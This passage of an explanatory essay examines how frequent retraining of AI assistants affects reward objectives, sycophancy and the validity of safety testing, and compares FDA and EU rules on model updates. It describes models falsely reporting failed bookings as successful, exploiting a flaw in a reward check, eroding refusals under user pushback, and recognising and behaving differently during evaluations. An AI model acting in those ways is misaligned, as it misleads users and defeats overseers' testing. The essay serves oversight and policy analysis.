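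The comparison with social media is most useful for deciding whom to measure. Li, Jiang and Liu cite research that found a positive link between social media use and wellbeing for some adolescents, a negative link for others, and almost no link for still others. Together with the 2% of users in the simulated experiment, this is a reason not to be too reassured by small average effects.

### Fresh reactions and faster repair

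A short cycle can also make a model less likely to overshoot, which is one of Cursor's arguments for it. Suppose users want an assistant to ask a clarifying question in 10 of every 100 conversations, and it currently never asks one. Each training step closes a tenth of the gap measured in its data. With fresh data after every step, 30 steps bring the assistant to 9.6 questions per 100 conversations. If all 30 steps use reactions to the original version, the measured gap stays at 10, so each step adds one question per 100 conversations and the assistant ends up asking 30.

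A developer that updates infrequently can avoid this by training less on each batch or by testing during training. The example shows only that a large update based on old reactions carries a risk that many small updates based on new reactions don't.

Fast updates can also repair faults sooner, but only faults that users object to. If an assistant starts to ask too many questions, people get annoyed, the reward falls, and the next update can correct the fault. If it starts to flatter them, many will be pleased. The majority who preferred the sycophantic GPT-4o in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues would have given a training system the wrong signal, and a faster system would have received it sooner. In the real GPT-4o episode of April 2025, staff fixed the problem by restoring older weights, not by training further on users' ratings.

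### Speed or objective?

Nathan Lambert worries about continual learning mainly because companies might use its fast feedback loop to serve the wrong objective. In a post that Transformer quotes, he wrote that a "rapid and personalized feedback loop" to a company's AI system could lead to dystopian outcomes. But he added, "Without corporate misaligned incentives, I'd be happy to have continual learning."

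Meta's test with heart reactions supports his point that the objective matters. Han and colleagues changed only the weight on predicted hearts and kept the schedule the same, so speed can't explain why the version with the highest weight was the least helpful. When hearts made up a 10 percentage point larger share of first-day feedback, the odds of returning in the second week were 8% higher, so training on hearts indirectly trained the model for something close to retention.

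The matching experiment would keep the reward the same and vary the update interval. Nobody appears to have published one with an assistant's real users, so what is known about the effect of update speed alone comes mostly from theory.

A thought experiment about two flight-booking assistants can at least separate update frequency from the choice of reward. The first updates every five hours and earns a reward only if the airline's system contains the booking the customer asked for. The second updates once a month and earns a reward when the customer thanks it.

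The fast assistant isn't rewarded for claiming that a failed booking succeeded, and it can adapt the same day an airline changes its website. But it may still find a flaw in the check, as Composer did in Cursor's reward, and a bad habit could reach every customer within hours. The slow assistant can be rewarded for reporting success even when a booking fails, as the model trained by Williams and colleagues was. The monthly schedule gives staff time to catch false reports before release, but only if they test for them.

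In the toy model, the objective largely determines whether the model leans 1.2u or 0.8u. A shorter update interval makes the effects of that objective, good or bad, appear sooner.

Training a model on task success doesn't guarantee that it will disagree with users when it should. In a study by Yang, Zehr and colleagues, OLMo 3 agreed with users' stated opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training, and 93.5% of the time after a further stage of reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check. The reason for the increase is unclear, and the same stage had little effect on the other model that went through it, so a reward for correct answers evidently doesn't control everything else a model learns.

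A shorter update cycle also limits which objectives a model can be trained on. A model that updates every five hours can learn only from what has happened within those five hours. That is long enough to see whether a programmer kept a code edit, but advice about a marriage or a tax return will have produced little evidence by then except whether the person seemed pleased. Shortening the cycle for a general-purpose assistant therefore tends to shift its training towards immediate approval, even if nobody decides to reward approval more.

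## What happens to safety testing when the model keeps changing?

A shorter update cycle leaves less time to test each new model before people use it. Safety testing usually depends on a fixed version. If OpenAI tests a set of weights and then releases the same weights, the results apply to the model people will use. If that model misbehaves, staff know which version was in service and can review what they changed. They can also restore an earlier checkpoint, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

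Even with ordinary releases, outside testers don't always get the exact product. In April 2026, SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter off. Testing without the filter is a good way to find out what a model knows, but it reveals little about how safe the finished product is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, couldn't verify that the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

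### How test results expire

In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argued that test results go out of date if a model's weights change while people are using it. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that learns whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. Before launch, evaluators find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known security flaws. Six months later its weights have changed, so those findings describe an earlier version of the model.

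CodeBot could become more dangerous without anyone intending it. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it learns from those conversations how to exploit the flaws. The essay calls this capability drift.

Refusals could also weaken. When CodeBot refuses a request, some users push back, saying they are security professionals. Most are telling the truth and are pleased when it gives in. If training rewards satisfaction, CodeBot learns to give in more often. The few attackers are pleased too, so their feedback doesn't correct this. Meta's test with heart reactions supports this argument, since users rarely rewarded refusals.

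The essay's third worry is that CodeBot could learn to recognize tests and behave more cautiously during them. Models can learn to do this without live learning. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, an ordinary release, reasoned about its evaluation environment. METR would be more worried about catastrophic misalignment if future models misbehaved much less in tests, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks traditional pre-release tests can't show whether this has happened, since they don't give evaluators deep access to a company's internal systems.

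Catastrophic forgetting is a further risk, because a model's training to refuse harmful requests is in the same weights that live learning changes.

The essay reports no experiments and describes continual learning at scale as still some way off for the most advanced models. But Cursor's Tab model, a product much like CodeBot, already existed.

### Fixed checkpoints in a fast cycle

A model can change constantly during training while users interact only with the copies that the developer deploys. In Composer's five-hour cycle, for example, Cursor tested a fixed checkpoint and then deployed that same checkpoint. The essay instead imagines weights that change with every interaction, which is only one possible design.

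Fixed checkpoints also keep faults traceable, provided that the developer records which one wrote each reply. Storage is cheap enough for this. If each Composer update changes about 50 gigabytes of weights, a year of five-hour updates takes up

1,752 × 50 gigabytes ≈ 88 terabytes,

plus one full copy of the model. At $20 per terabyte a month, keeping every version would cost about $1,800 a month by the end of the year.

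Suppose staff discover a serious fault after four days, when Cursor has deployed about 19 new versions. They can find the first faulty version in about five tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating. This works only if the fault appeared suddenly, because a gradual change has no first faulty version.

Some recommenders don't even have a clear checkpoint. Monolith updates its embedding rows and shared network on different schedules, so the exact combination in use at any moment may never have existed on the training machines.

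### Tests that take longer than the update

Automated regression tests, which check whether an update has broken something that worked before, can fit within a five-hour cycle. A program can put thousands of questions to a new checkpoint and score the answers within hours. Outside evaluators need much longer because they may have to design new tests, try to get around safeguards and read the results.

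miclchen collected several of the periods below in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. The GPT-5 figure is from the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). The last column gives the number of five-hour updates that would fit into each period.

| Model and outside evaluator | Length of access or testing | Five-hour updates in that time |
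|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025), longest access for any evaluator | more than 2 weeks, up to 3 | 67 to 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025), UK AI Security Institute | less than a week | up to 33 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025), METR | 2 weeks | 67 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026), SecureBio | 8 days | 38 |

SecureBio ran two kinds of test on GPT-5.5. The first used fixed questions to measure expert knowledge of biology, and the model scored above all the human experts. The second gave it tasks to carry out as an agent, and its results were strong but less conclusive. A developer could automate the fixed questions and run them on every update. The agent tasks are harder to repeat that often because inconclusive results require more work.

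Automated tests also catch only what staff have thought to test for, which is how GPT-4o's sycophancy got past OpenAI's evaluations.

One compromise is to run quick tests on every checkpoint and slow ones on a few. But if the developer keeps updating the model during an eight-day evaluation, the model in service will be 38 versions newer than the tested one by the end. The results would still be useful if the developer could show that little had changed between the two. METR already does some of its work by period as well as by model, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists risk assessment exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026.

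### Small changes that add up

Showing that little has changed is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model refuses 98% of a set of harmful requests, and the developer approves any update that lowers this rate by no more than half a percentage point. Each update lowers it by 0.2 points, so each one passes. After 30 updates, or just over six days at Composer's pace, the refusal rate is

98 − 30 × 0.2 = 92%.

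The model now complies with 8% of the harmful requests, up from 2%. If the developer had compared each update with the original version and allowed a total drop of 1 percentage point in the refusal rate, the sixth update would have failed, at 96.8%.

Comparison with an old version also makes drift easier to distinguish from chance. If the developer draws 1,000 new requests for each test, the measured refusal rate will typically be off by about

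√(0.98 × 0.02 / 1,000) ≈ 0.44 points.

With 1,000 requests per version, a fall of 0.2 points is too small to detect, but a fall of 6 points is obvious. Even with 40,000 requests per version, a 0.2-point fall would be only about twice the typical error in the comparison. The 1-point limit would also be imprecise with the smaller sample, so updates might stop a few versions early or late.

EU insurance rules already deal with cumulative change. Insurers use internal models to calculate their risks, and EIOPA's *Changes to the internal model* sets out what they must document when they change one. If "a combination of minor changes" has a material impact on the model's outputs, the insurer has to compare the outputs before and after the changes.

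An old reference version doesn't help with behavior that the tests don't cover. Frequent testing can also weaken the tests themselves. If staff discard every checkpoint that fails and continue training from those that pass, they gradually select for models that do well on those particular test questions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is similarly concerned that a model under constant evaluation may learn from the evaluations how to pass them. Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some questions out of the routine tests and replacing them regularly.

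### Testing an assistant with an empty memory

An assistant's behavior can also change while its weights stay fixed. A real user may have years of stored memories, so a test on a new account with none would miss the extra sycophancy that Bensal and colleagues found when models read extracted memories.

Developers could run their safety tests with a range of invented user profiles, some short and some representing years of use. But they can't test every user's saved memories, and a model with new weights may respond differently to old memories. Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't remove a bad memory, because memories are stored separately from the weights.

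Developers can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with parts of the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must test their most advanced models under conditions that match the expected use, for example with equivalent tools and surrounding software. A memory system is part of that software, so a test with memory switched off would seem to fall short for an assistant that normally uses it.

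### Limits, logs and separate weights

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes four responses to changing weights, none of them fully developed. The first is a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state, with an automatic retest if it exceeds that limit.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, discusses how to measure such drift. A developer can compare two versions' overall abilities or their answers to individual questions. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an average hides. If an update makes a model fail 50 questions it used to get right and pass 50 it used to get wrong, its score stays the same even though its behavior has changed. It takes less work to estimate the change from the amount of computation or data used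 in training, but researchers would first need to establish how well these predict behavior.

Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that guarantees in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt one will appear soon. A drift limit would therefore require testing each checkpoint after training and blocking any that exceeds the limit.

The Oxford proposal also includes detailed logs of what a model learned from live use. These would help investigators trace a fault to its source but wouldn't prevent it. They would also hold a lot of information from users' conversations.

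Another idea is to keep safety behavior in fixed weights and update only the others. Training an adapter on a frozen model works roughly this way. But the model's answers depend on both sets of weights, so an adapter can weaken refusals even though the original weights haven't changed.

Finally, regulators could replace one-off approval with continuous certification, monitoring a model's behavior in real time. The essay also expresses hope that staff will eventually be able to inspect the model's internal features. If they knew which 50 features produced refusals, they could check those after every batch of training and might notice damage before behavior changed. When the essay was written, researchers had no mature tools for tracking such features through training.

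### Approving medical AI updates in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve some changes to AI medical devices before they happen. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without a new application for each one. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (final version, August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact.

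In a January 2025 presentation, FDA staff gave the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it to work faster, as long as it still meets set levels of sensitivity (the share of real cases it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy cases it correctly clears). A retrained version that was 20% faster and equally accurate could go into use without a new application. Using the system with a different dose of its imaging drug would need a new application, because the plan didn't cover that.

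The FDA also guards against cumulative drift. The manufacturer has to compare the unchanged device with a version that includes each change, then discuss the combined effect of all the changes. A company that seeks clearance because its new device is equivalent to an existing one must compare it with the existing device as it was before any planned changes. Otherwise each new device could be slightly worse than the last.

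*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update under such a plan. The updated version of Fibresolve, an AI system for diagnosing a lung disease, had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original device and perform no worse than the previous version in patient subgroups.

These plans are optional and still uncommon. Only 28 of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024 (16.7%) had one, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*.

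The method would be hard to apply to a general-purpose assistant. A medical device has an intended use and, in these examples, a clear measure of accuracy. The FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify. A developer that trains an assistant on millions of conversations can't list in advance what the assistant will learn. It could specify the training method, the tests and the minimum scores, but the tests would cover only part of what people use the assistant for.

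### How EU rules treat model updates

The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for "high-risk" AI systems that continue to learn in use. As Pacchiardi and colleagues explain, a change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider planned it, documented it and included it in the original assessment. The main requirements for high-risk systems aren't in force yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

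The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a new checkpoint is not a new model, whether it comes after a month or five hours. Providers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout that lifecycle. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

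A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), that company becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. This could affect companies such as Cursor, which built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Under the European Commission's code, signatories run light tests, such as automated ones, at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain time or amount of training. They must complete a full risk assessment before they release a deliberate change that materially alters what the model can do or tends to do, but they don't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that still apply. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations in a full assessment. In 20 business days, a model updated every five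 hours would be updated about 134 times.

A developer could update an assistant every day under the code only if most updates were too small to count as material. A change is material if it undermines the reasons the developer gave for considering the model's risks acceptable. This suggests comparing the model with the version in the last full report rather than with yesterday's checkpoint, so small changes should count once they add up. It is less clear whether an unexpected habit learned from users is a "deliberate" change, since the developer chose to train the model but didn't choose that result. If it isn't deliberate, the developer may update its report within a reasonable time after discovering the habit, when people are already using the changed model.

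The code also lets developers skip some work, including outside evaluation, for a version that is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must have gone through a full assessment or been on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. So a developer can't normally justify each version by comparing it with one that also skipped part of the assessment. For their most capable models, signatories must send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions. At Composer's pace, a developer would release almost 880 updates in that time.

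Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order companies to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", so it may first settle in private how these rules apply to live retraining.
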